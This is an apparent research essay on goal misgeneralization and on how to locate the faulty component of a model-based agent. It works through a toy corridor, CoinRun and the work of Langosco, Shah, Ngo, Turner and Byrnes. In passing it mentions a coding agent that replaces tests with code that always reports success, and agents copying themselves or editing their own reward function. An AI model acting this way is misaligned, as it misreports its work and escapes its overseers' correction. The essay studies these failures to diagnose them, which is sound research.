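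Lambert and colleagues showed that a model's overall accuracy reveals little about such errors. They took a dynamics model with which a planner scored 176 at pole balancing, and used an optimiser to adjust only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The optimiser searched for changes that lowered the planner's score, with a heavy penalty for making the model's predictions worse. The score fell to 98, while the model's accuracy on validation data slightly improved.

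This experiment shows that mistakes too small to affect a standard accuracy measure can change what a planner does. It doesn't show that planners look for a model's mistakes, because the optimiser found the harmful errors and the planner only acted on them. Across 1,000 pole-balancing models, the correlation between accuracy and score was 0.59 when accuracy was measured on expert runs and about zero (−0.06) when it was measured across all states.

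Continued training can hide the bias. Suppose the agent with ten corridors goes on learning. It enters the corridor with the highest forecast, observes a reward of 1 and corrects the forecast to 1. Then it does the same with the next most overrated corridor. After about five corrections, no forecast is above 1, and the agent has no reason to enter the corridors it has underrated. An experimenter who now checks the corridors the agent enters will find perfect forecasts, because the only remaining errors are underestimates for the corridors it avoids.

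In a trained agent, the predictor's errors on the options the agent takes should be compared with its errors on the options the agent passes over. This comparison needs a control, because DreamerV3's predictor underestimated rare rewards for a reason unrelated to choice. One possible control is the same predictor, trained on the same recordings, with a random agent choosing the options. Neither Lambert and colleagues nor Eysenbach and colleagues measured a reward predictor's errors separately from those of the dynamics model, so their work leaves open whether agents exploit the reward predictor in particular.

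## Locating the component behind an off-distribution failure

The tests so far change one component and look for an effect on behaviour. After a failure, designers have to reason from the behaviour back to the component. Here, they need to know which component made the corridor agent walk to the right wall although the coin was in cell 1. Researchers would probably call this failure goal misgeneralization, but definitions of that term rely on different evidence, and at least one does not refer to what is inside the agent.

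### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is optimising a different reward. They call the designers' reward the intended objective and the apparent one the behavioural objective. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random in the new environment has a capability failure instead.

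To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. Either a goal-directed agent was pursuing some reward function $R$, or the path came from a device $d$, a fixed rule that turns what it senses into a move. Each explanation gets a probability, averaged over everything it allows with prior weights $\eta$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

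A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average over its paths, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

Suppose a goal-directed agent in the corridor walks straight to a target, which is equally likely to be any of the ten cells. Only a target in cell 9 produces the walk from cell 4 to cell 9, so $p_{\text{agt}}$ is 1/10. If a device has a separate, randomly chosen move for each cell, $p_{\text{dev}}$ for those five steps is 1/32, and the walk counts as goal-directed. But if a device can't tell the cells apart and makes the same move everywhere, $p_{\text{dev}}$ is 1/2, and the same walk counts as the work of a device.

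The method is more convincing on longer paths with turns. In a 20×20 grid, Langosco and colleagues compared a path that led to the goal's old location with one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculated probability that the path came from an agent was 0.9999 for the first and 0.07 for the second. They concede that choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

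"Low reward" is also vague. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues never define it formally. They propose comparing an agent's outcome with what would have happened had it not been deployed, and call anything worse detrimental. Without an agent, the corridor's coin goes uncollected and the return is 0. The agent at the wall also gets 0, so it is not detrimental by this standard, even though the best possible return is 0.81.

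*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds a condition about capability. A model is capable of a task if designers can tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could train a model from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning. In goal misgeneralization, the model is capable of what the intended goal requires in the new setting, but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. This definition doesn't require the model to represent any goal internally.

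One of their examples closely resembles a planner with a bad reward predictor. An assistant books flights for Alice, who strongly prefers non-stop flights and also likes cheap daytime flights. It learns weights for cost, number of stops and night flying from her past choices, then books the flight with the highest score. Weights of −1, −5 and −3 match her preferences, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain the same past choices. With the second set, the assistant books an expensive night flight, the worst option for her. It is still capable of booking the right flight, because the designers can simply change the weights.

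Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, informally define goal misgeneralization as behaviour in a new setting that competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one. By their definition, a policy plans towards *internally-represented goals* if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, a 2018 agent that simulates many action sequences and sums the rewards its reward model predicts for each. If that reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, they count those representations as the agent's goals.

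### CoinRun

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. When the coin then appeared in random places, they still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

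The best-known case of goal misgeneralization can't show that a reward predictor learned the wrong thing, because the agents had no reward predictor. Langosco and colleagues trained them with PPO, a model-free method, and the agents' network had only two outputs, a policy and a value predictor (the "critic").

They examined the critic and the policy separately. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's value was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. PPO needs the critic only for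 training, so the critic had no effect on the agent's actions at test time.

### A better dynamics model can make the failure worse

Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond to understanding the environment dynamics and the reward function". A model-based agent has a separate component for each. Ngo and colleagues imagine a planner that simulates trajectories with a learned transition model (a dynamics model) and evaluates them with a learned reward model. In their example, improving the transition model would usually reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

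The corridor gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the planner has $w=0.3$, which makes the wall its target, and a dynamics model so poor that the agent effectively moves at random. From cell 4, the agent reaches the coin in cell 1 before the wall in cell 9 with probability 5/8. If a better model lets it step towards the wall 60% of the time, that probability falls to 27%. It falls to 4% at 75%, and to zero with a perfect model. In the training corridor, the same improvements get the agent to the coin sooner, so the designers would see steady progress.

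In some Atari experiments from 2018, agents competently pursued a flawed learned reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) reports that the learned reward functions tended to give reward in states where the game's own reward was only expected later. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The learned function gave reward at the top rung, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. This isn't a pure case of goal misgeneralization, in which the policy scores badly on the reward that trained it, because the flaw was in the training objective.

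### Four agents that walk to the wall

A wrong reward predictor is only one possible cause of an off-distribution failure. The four agents below all start in cell 4 with the coin in cell 1 and walk right.

Agent A plans to the end of the corridor with $w=0.3$. It forecasts 0.3 for the coin and 0.7 for the bare wall, so going left scores 0.243 and going right scores 0.459.

Agent B has a perfect reward predictor but searches only two steps ahead. Beyond that, it relies on the value predictor it learned in training, which leads it to go right. We assume it chooses a direction once and keeps to it.

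Agent C also has a perfect reward predictor, but it acts from a policy without planning. The coin was always in cell 9 during its imagined training, and the policy goes right with probability 0.964 in every cell, wherever the coin is.

Agent D plans to the end with a perfect reward predictor, but its observation encoder always places the coin in cell 9. In its simulations, walking right earns 0.656 and walking left earns nothing. A dynamics model that moved the coin to the wall during the simulation would have the same effect.

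*Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of why planners with visual world models fail, mentions a check from machine translation that separates search errors from model errors. Researchers have the model score a correct translation. If that translation scores higher than the model's own output, the search failed to find it. Otherwise, the scoring is at fault.

In the corridor, the correct plan is to walk left to the coin. Designers can run that whole plan through the agent's world model, add up the predicted rewards without any learned value, and compare the total with the total for the plan to walk to the wall. For agents B and C, the coin plan scores 0.81 and the wall plan scores 0, so their forecasts are fine and the fault is in how they choose. The wall plan scores higher for agent A, by 0.459 to 0.243, and for agent D, by 0.656 to 0.

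To separate A from D, the designers give the reward predictor the true state of the corridor. A's predicted reward at the coin stays at 0.3, while D's rises to 1. To separate B from C, they let the agent search one step deeper. B then turns left, but the change doesn't apply to C because C doesn't search.

Failures like D's also occur in larger systems. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models on altered versions of their usual tasks, where each part is familiar but the combination is rare in the training data. A world model trained on Push-T, a pushing task, did poorly on Avoid-T, which requires only familiar two-dimensional movement.

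*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) shows why a correct reward predictor may not help. In its example, a ship earns 10 points for hitting a target and 20 for a bullseye, and the explosion shows which it was. A flawed dynamics model can generate an image that never occurs in the game, and no amount of ordinary data would determine the right reward for it. In the experiments, planning could fail catastrophically even with a perfect reward function, but could work well with reward models learned to account for the dynamics model's flaws.

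In the swap test, a successful repair doesn't prove where the fault was, because a repair to one component can compensate for a fault in another. Suppose the designers give agent D a predictor that predicts a reward of 1 for cell 1 whatever is there. D turns left and gets the coin, although its original predictor was correct and its new one is wrong.

| Agent | Observation that exposes it | Repair that should work | Verdict: Langosco and colleagues | Verdict: Shah and colleagues | Verdict: Ngo and colleagues |
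|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reward predictor with $w=0.3$, full search | Given the true state, it forecasts 0.3 at the coin and 0.7 at the bare wall | Retrain the reward predictor with the coin away from the wall | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the wrong goal is in the reward predictor |
| B: perfect reward predictor, two-step search, old values | One more step of search turns it left | Search deeper or update the value predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes by behaviour; whether the wrong goal is inside is debatable |
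| C: policy fixed by imagined training | Replacing the reward predictor changes nothing | Train the policy on states with the coin elsewhere | Yes | Depends on how the designers may tune it | Yes by behaviour, but with no internal goal |
| D: coin encoded at the wall | Its world model shows the coin in cell 9 | Retrain the encoder or dynamics model | Yes | No, a failure of capability | No, if the internal goal decides |

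The verdicts under Langosco and colleagues' definition, which assume devices with a separate move for each cell, are identical because the definition uses only the path and the reward. The verdict can also change with details that have little to do with goals. If agent B searches again before every move, it shuttles between cells 6 and 7. No target explains that path, but a device with a fixed move for each cell produces it with probability 1/16. The verdict then changes to a capability failure, although none of B's learned components has changed.

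Shah and colleagues' capability condition excludes agent D. D can't go to a coin whose position it doesn't register, just as their flight assistant can't choose flights by a property that none of its features represents.

Agent C is harder to classify because whether it counts as capable depends on the tuning method. With more reinforcement learning, C walks straight from cell 4 to the coin in about one episode in 21,000, compared with one in eight for an untrained policy that moves at random. Training from scratch would be faster, so C isn't capable by this method.

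Imitation gives the opposite answer, that C was capable all along. As before, C's preference for going right splits into $u$, its tendency to follow the coin, and $v$, its tendency to go right regardless. At the start $u=0$ and $v=3.29$. If C imitates three steps left towards the coin, with a learning rate of 1, $u$ rises to 2.20 and $v$ falls to 1.09. C then steps towards a coin on its left with probability 0.75, and it behaves as before in the training corridor because $u+v$ is unchanged.

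Ngo and colleagues' idea of an internal goal fits agent A best. Agent D's goal is the coin and only its model of the corridor is wrong, so a better world model would fix its failure instead of making it worse. Agent B is ambiguous. Ngo and colleagues' idea includes implicit representations that play the same role as a reward model, and the value predictor plays that role in a two-step search. But the value predictor could equally be an outdated estimate of how to reach the coin.

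### Showing the agent the new reward

Designers can't always inspect components separately, particularly when the components share layers. A simpler test is to lead the agent to the coin's new position, let it receive the reward, return it to cell 4 and see whether it changes course. How quickly it changes course depends on which components have to be updated.

Suppose each visit produces one gradient step on the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1. Agent A's forecast at the coin rises from 0.3 to 0.44, 0.55 and then 0.64. After the third visit, going left scores 0.52, which beats 0.459, so the agent turns around. Agent B's reward predictor needs no correction, but the value of cell 2 has to rise from 0.531 to above 0.81. This takes five visits if the value predictor stores a separate number for each cell.

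Agent C's reward predictor is also already correct, so only more policy training can help. The visits still help because Dreamer-style imagined training starts from recorded states. Once a visit to cell 2 is recorded, imagined sequences can start there, next to the coin. The policy steps left in about one in 28 of these sequences, and those can start to change its behavior.

Agent D may never learn, because it receives a reward of 1 in a cell it registers as empty. Neither the coin feature nor the wall feature is on there, so there is no weight to adjust. If its predictor could also learn a separate reward for each cell, D would go to cell 1 without registering the coin there. Moving the coin again, to cell 2, would reveal this. An agent that passes that test too may still have learned to pursue the reward signal instead of the coin.

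All of this requires learning to be on. A frozen reward predictor is a fixed function of the state, or of the state and action, and doesn't take the observed reward as input. With learning off, agent A still scores the left plan at 0.243 after a thousand rewards. Its failure would show only that the agent can't respond to the correction, and a frozen agent with a perfect predictor and the wrong policy would fail in the same way.

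A frozen agent can pass only if, like Branwen's lever-pulling network, it receives past rewards as an input and has learned to use them. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that received them but didn't use them. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training a partner bot sometimes showed it the right order. At test, they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, collected repeated negative rewards, and did far worse than a random policy. The rewards were in its observations, so it could in principle have detected the mistake. But the training partner had always been right, so the agent had never learned to stop following a bad one.

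Learning during deployment may also correct an agent too late. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent that never stopped learning was rewarded for chopping trees, which regrew more slowly when few were left. As it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the minimum regrowth rate was set to zero, it drove the trees extinct, and no later learning could bring them back.

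An agent that changes course hasn't necessarily lost its old goal, either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 model-free agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested every agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects. A single score per object predicted which one an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were mostly coherent even though they had never been trained to choose between such pairs. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. Similarly, a corridor agent that has learned to turn left for the coin may still favour the right wall when there is no coin nearby.

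### Repairs that remove the ambiguity

The coin and the wall coincided in training, so designers can also repair the failure by separating them in the training levels. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues, using a different algorithm, varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere. Such a change could help all four corridor agents without the designers first finding the faulty component, because every learned component would be trained on coins away from the wall.

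Designers who can't get rewards from new levels can keep several hypotheses about the reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with ACE, a proprietary algorithm. Their agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward. From the recorded images, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at an example image for each candidate and chose the coin reward, which the agent then trained on for 100,000 steps.

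| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of both reward hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Coin hypothesis, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first two rows are high because an agent that goes right often runs into the coin by accident. Over that baseline, standard training gained 3.63 points and the agent with human help gained 16.20. The agent with human help still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The paper gives few details of how ACE finds its hypotheses, so it is hard to judge whether the approach would work elsewhere.

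In the corridor, averaging a coin hypothesis and a wall hypothesis gives the predictor with $w=0.5$, which sends the agent to whichever is nearer. One human answer sets $w$ to 1 and fixes agent A from every starting point. It doesn't help agents B, C and D, whose predictors were already right. Armstrong and colleagues' agent needed the extra training on the chosen hypothesis because correcting a reward function doesn't by itself change a policy.

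Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, change which levels the agent trains on. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return of the policy $\pi$:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary picks levels to maximise it.

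Suppose the coin is in cell 9 in 99% of the corridor's training levels and in cell 1 in the remaining 1%. A policy that always goes right loses 0.81 in the rare level, but this lowers its average return by only 0.0081, and training may well stop before correcting it. An adversary that chooses levels by regret would pick the rare level every time, so the policy's average loss would be 0.81.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels separate the true goal from a proxy such as the wall, and training can return any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can return a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, because that policy loses at most 1 on a fraction $\alpha$ of levels, or at most $\alpha$ on average. Under minimax regret, the ideal policy has no regret in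 any level, so any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level. Its return is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under any mix of those levels at deployment.

Experiments tested this on simulated mice in mazes, with separating levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training mix. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training failed until about 10% of the levels had it elsewhere, while every regret-based method succeeded from 1%. With the best adversary, which could also edit levels and computed the exact maximum return for each one, agents generalized well in all three environments at every non-zero percentage tested.

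The best possible return is hard to work out, so a practical substitute is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. This substitute failed in the most complex environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The agent seldom got high returns by chance in the separating levels there, and the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. In the corridor, an agent that has never reached the coin in cell 1 has a highest achieved return of 0, so its estimated regret is 0 instead of 0.81 and the adversary gains nothing by choosing the level.

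Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume a reliable reward signal in the separating levels. They mention world models as a possible source of training levels, but an agent's own reward predictor might not provide that signal. If the adversary takes its rewards from agent A's predictor, walking to the wall has the highest predicted return, 0.459, when the coin is in cell 1. The policy that always goes right then has no regret, so the adversary leaves out the one level that could correct it.

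## What this means for claims about goal misgeneralization

A diagnosis covers one agent, but AI safety researchers usually want to make claims about trained agents in general. The best-known claim is that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that outside its training conditions, an agent tends to keep its skills but lose the goal its designers wanted. *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* gives a reason to expect this. An aligned goal has to generalize well enough to stop a capable agent from adopting power-seeking strategies, and that gets harder as the agent gets better at identifying useful strategies.

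Model-based agents look like good test cases for claims about goal misgeneralization, because they seem to keep capabilities and goals in separate components. This view draws on a remark by Langosco and colleagues that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding its reward function.

### A goal as something the agent understands

Langosco and colleagues studied reinforcement learning because, in supervised learning, it is hard to tell a failure of ability from a failure of aim. Reinforcement learning has a cleaner formalism, with one function for how states change and another for what earns reward. But those functions describe the environment, and the agent need not have the same two parts.

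The remark also treats a goal as knowledge, but an agent can know what is rewarded without pursuing it. Someone can understand the rules of a lottery perfectly and have no wish to play. In the corridor, the agent with a perfect reward predictor and a policy that always goes right knows the reward function, but it still walks away from the coin.

The correspondence can also fail in the other direction. If the corridor planner has a perfect reward predictor and the coin stays in cell 9, but the controls are swapped, the command "right" moves the agent left. With learning off, the dynamics model keeps predicting the old movements, so the agent keeps choosing "right" and walks from cell 4 to cell 0. Under the same assumptions as for the walk to the wall, this path has probability 1/10 for a goal-directed agent and 1/16 for a device. The reward is 0, so the walk counts as goal misgeneralization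 under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, although only the agent's dynamics model is wrong.

They wrote that the correspondence holds "roughly", and their definition doesn't rely on it. The correspondence is exact for one kind of agent, a planner that searches to the end of its plans. Even for that agent, we may identify the wrong component if we look only at its path.

### Accurate states and inaccurate rewards

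A world model's state predictions can stay accurate off-distribution while its reward predictions do not. This happens in the corridor planner with $w=0.3$. When the coin moves to cell 1, the planner still predicts every movement correctly, but its reward predictions are off by 0.7 at both the coin and the bare wall.

This pattern comes partly from the designers' choice of test. Moving the coin breaks the link between the wall and the reward but doesn't change the rules of movement. Swapping the controls makes every predicted movement wrong, while the predicted reward for each cell stays right. A fair comparison would need both kinds of change. Even then, there is some reason to expect dynamics models to do better, because a five-step walk to the coin tests the dynamics model five times but contains only one non-zero reward.

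What the finding implies about goals depends on what uses the predicted reward. If nothing does, as in model-free agents that predict reward only to shape their features, the finding only compares two kinds of knowledge. Such an agent could have a predictor with $w=0$, which attributes all the reward to the wall, and a policy with $u=3.29$ and $v=0$, which steps towards the coin with probability 0.964 wherever the coin is. Its reward predictions would be as wrong as this predictor can make them, but it would still usually collect the coin. At most, the bad predictions are weak evidence that the features the predictor shares with the policy don't separate coins from walls.

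If the agent is a planner that maximises predicted reward, the finding is relevant to its goals, because errors in predicted reward are errors in the objective it plans for. The agent then uses its accurate dynamics model to pursue that mistaken objective. This supports the claim that knowledge generalizes further than goals, but only for agents that consult a reward predictor when they act. The planner gets the coin at $w=0.5$ but not at $w=0.4$, although its reward predictions are almost equally wrong in both cases. It would therefore be more useful to measure how often the errors change which plan ranks highest.

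Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) gives a further argument for the general claim. Training can correct an agent's values only while they are still open to change, but poor capabilities always hurt its performance. This is a serious reason to expect an asymmetry between values and capabilities in agents whose values have become fixed.

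The argument that experience corrects a wrong map but not a wrong goal is much weaker for a planner whose reward predictor is still learning, because observed rewards correct wrong reward forecasts too. Suppose the planner with $w=0.3$ keeps walking to the bare wall and takes one gradient step on the squared error after each visit, with a learning rate of 0.1. Its reward forecast for the wall falls from 0.7 to 0.56, 0.45 and then 0.36. After the third visit, walking right scores 0.235 and walking left scores 0.243, so the agent goes left. Correcting its objective took three visits, which is not obviously slower than correcting a wrong map.

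A Dreamer-style agent uses predicted reward only to score imagined rollouts during training, so the finding is almost no evidence of what the agent pursues at deployment. In the corridor, the coin never moved during training, so the value of $w$ had no effect on that training. If researchers trained a hundred such agents with different values of $w$, the reward predicted at the moved coin would not help them guess which agents would fetch it.

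The evidence has to come from the policy and the value predictor, or critic, and these can disagree. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic valued the end wall while the policy just moved right. They describe the policy's aim as "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", and point out that a policy could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the true values. In a Dreamer agent, a proxy can also enter through the reward predictor, because the critic learns mostly from predicted reward. Testing the critic can help explain how the policy's training went wrong, but to learn what the policy pursues, researchers have to put it in situations where the candidate goals require different moves.

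### Was there a goal to miss?

The reinforcement view seems to have a more radical consequence. Researchers often divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means finding a loss or reward function that captures what the designers want, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to adopt that function as its goal. Turner's 2022 essay rejects this division. He thinks a loss function is a tool that "chisels" computations into a network, so it doesn't have to express the goal the designers want the network to have.

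A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though the trainer doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake. Turner concludes that reward isn't the kind of thing that could be a goal. In *Four usages of "loss" in AI*, he says that calling a loss function "aligned" encourages bad habits of thought at best.

Turner also argues that people acquire their values without adopting the goal of their own reward circuitry. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to activate that circuitry. By the inner and outer alignment account, his loyalty is an inner alignment failure, and so are altruism and love of family. Turner infers that the only process known to produce human values counts as a failure under this account.

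If reward never expressed a goal, there may seem to have been no correct goal for an agent to miss. The corridor agent at the wall would have generalized as its updates led it to, and there would be no sense in which it misgeneralized.

This doesn't follow, because the standard can come from the designers instead of the reward. A chisel looks nothing like a statue, but a sculptor can still carve the wrong statue with it. Turner describes the central problem as controlling how an AI generalizes, so that rewards lead to the cognition we want. This assumes that some ways of generalizing are wrong. Shah and colleagues already define goal misgeneralization relative to the intended goal.

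Turner's essay also contains a dialogue between himself and an imagined Hubinger, which reaches nearly the same position and which Hubinger accepted as a reasonable picture of his view. In its example, a trainer watches an agent through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever the agent reaches a gold coin at the end of a maze. The rewards would fit "touch a metal disk" just as well, and they would be easy to fake, for instance by replacing the window with a convincing display. The imagined Hubinger holds that neither problem matters in principle if the agent comes to care about gold coins, since that is what the trainer had in mind. In practice, the trainer would probably need further rewards to rule out an agent that also wants silver coins. Turner disagrees with this view less than with the demand for a reward function that is safe to maximise.

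*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent tries to bring about, from a success metric, which measures how well the agent did. This distinction may help explain why the radical conclusion is tempting. In the corridor, the observed reward is a success metric and holding the coin is a target state. Turner makes a good case that training an agent on a metric need not make that metric its target. But the designers can still have hoped the agent would learn a particular target, and it can have failed to do so.

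Appealing to intentions doesn't always work, though, because designers can compute a reward function in any corridor but may have no intention about situations they never imagined. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization *if* the agent was supposed to collect lines rather than gems. Designers who had never thought about red lines couldn't say which choice was the mistake. In that case I think the radical conclusion is right, but it is wrong about the corridor, where everyone knows the designers wanted the coin.

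### Byrnes's two kinds of failure

Byrnes keeps a version of the inner and outer distinction for agents that plan with a learned critic, and ties it to their components. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he separates two failures:

- In *specification gaming*, the reward function itself pays for behaviour that the programmer didn't want. An example is a coding agent that earns points for passing tests and replaces the tests with code that always reports success.
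- In *goal misgeneralization*, the learned value function no longer agrees with the reward function. The agent consults the value function when it judges a plan, so an unfamiliar plan can look good to it and earn nothing.

Byrnes's clearest example of the second failure is people who avoid an addictive drug. Their reward circuitry would respond strongly to the drug, but their learned values lead them to refuse it. Some people with an addiction even take medication that blunts the reward. Byrnes admits the example may seem puzzling, because refusing the drug is sensible. He asks the reader to imagine being a programmer who wrote the reward function and now has an agent that wants to edit it.

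By his definitions, specification gaming is therefore judged against the programmer's intentions and goal misgeneralization against the reward function. An agent can fail by both standards and still behave well, as the corridor example shows. In the table, the coin is in cell 1 for the first two agents. For the other two, it is in cell 9, and a button in cell 0 mistakenly gives a reward of 10.

| Reward function | What the planner forecasts | Where it goes | Byrnes's classification |
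|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the coin | 1 for the coin | Coin | No failure |
| 1 for the coin | 0.3 for the coin, 0.7 for the bare wall | Wall | Goal misgeneralization |
| 1 for the coin, 10 for the button | Both correctly | Button | Specification gaming |
| 1 for the coin, 10 for the button | Only the coin, as it has never pressed the button | Coin | Both, and they cancel out |

Byrnes considers the cancellation in the last row possible but unlikely in general. It is also fragile, since a single accidental press would teach this planner about the button. Shah and colleagues would measure the last agent against the intended goal, and by that measure it has done nothing wrong.

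Byrnes uses "value function", "reward model" and "critic" as names for the same thing. This is reasonable for his purposes, but it hides the difference between a planner with a wrong reward predictor and a planner with a correct reward predictor but outdated values. In his earlier *The technical alignment problem* (2022), inner alignment means that the learned value function's estimate of a plan agrees with the plan's eventual reward. Taken literally, this definition also makes the agent with swapped controls inner-misaligned, because it expects 0.656 from choosing "right" and gets 0, even though its only error is about movement.

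A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why reward should be distinguished from value. Their agent got reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. This agent was model-free and had no reward predictor. A model-based agent with a perfect reward predictor could make the same mistake. It would correctly predict no reward for collecting a key, but would still seek out useless keys if it relied on a value predictor trained when keys were scarce.

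Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two failures apart by the agent's score on its training reward, which is high if the agent exploits a badly specified reward and low if it misgeneralizes. This works only if somebody evaluates that reward in the new situation, and the result can be surprising.

Suppose the designers speed up learning in the corridor with a bonus of 0.25 for each new cell the agent reaches to the right of its start, like the dog's treats. In training, the straight walk to the coin earns 1.68. When the coin moves to cell 1, the straight walk to the wall earns 1.02 and the straight walk to the coin earns 0.81. The agent still takes the same path to the wall, but the failure is now a badly specified reward rather than goal misgeneralization, because the reward itself favors the wall over the coin.

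Even if an agent never stops learning, the correction can come too late, as it did for the agent that cut down nearly all the trees. Byrnes gives two examples of plans where this could happen: an agent copying itself to another computer and an agent editing its own reward function. The planner could make three trips to a bare wall and still learn from them, so its quick recovery is little reassurance about mistakes that an agent can make only once.

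### What to state before using the term

Checking the training set-up can show that an apparent case of goal misgeneralization is something else. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which would nevertheless explain how best to rob a grocery store. The people who rated its answers during training had instructions to prioritise helpfulness, so such an answer might well have earned a high reward, whereas goal misgeneralization means competently pursuing something that would have earned a low one.

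A report of goal misgeneralization should therefore begin with the intended goal and the reward the agent actually trained on. It should then describe the agent's design, including whether any component used predicted reward at deployment and whether the agent was still learning then. It should also specify which sense of "objective" it uses, which component was at fault and which test showed this. The entries for the corridor planner and the CoinRun agent would be as follows.

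| What to state | Corridor planner with $w=0.3$ | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal and training reward | The coin; 1 for the coin, 0 otherwise | The coin; 10 for the coin, 0 otherwise |
| Design | Searches to the end of its plans and maximises predicted reward; learning off | Model-free policy trained with a critic; no reward predictor; learning off |
| Sense of "objective" | Decision objective: an unequal mixture of coin and wall | Attributed goal: moving right |
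| Component at fault | Reward predictor | Policy; the critic is also wrong but doesn't choose actions |
| Test | Given the true state, it forecasts 0.3 at the coin and 0.7 at the bare wall | The agent went through a permeable end wall all 114 times it got there |

The test should also rule out other descriptions of the goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives, such as reaching a tall wall that faces left, might explain their agents' behaviour. The permeable wall counts against that objective, because an agent whose goal was to reach the wall would have stopped there.

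Researchers who can't examine an agent's components can still report that it crossed the level competently but missed the coin. They can call this goal misgeneralization in the behavioural sense, as long as they don't infer that the agent contains a planner or a stored goal. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur without any learned optimisation process, and that their experiments don't demonstrate one.
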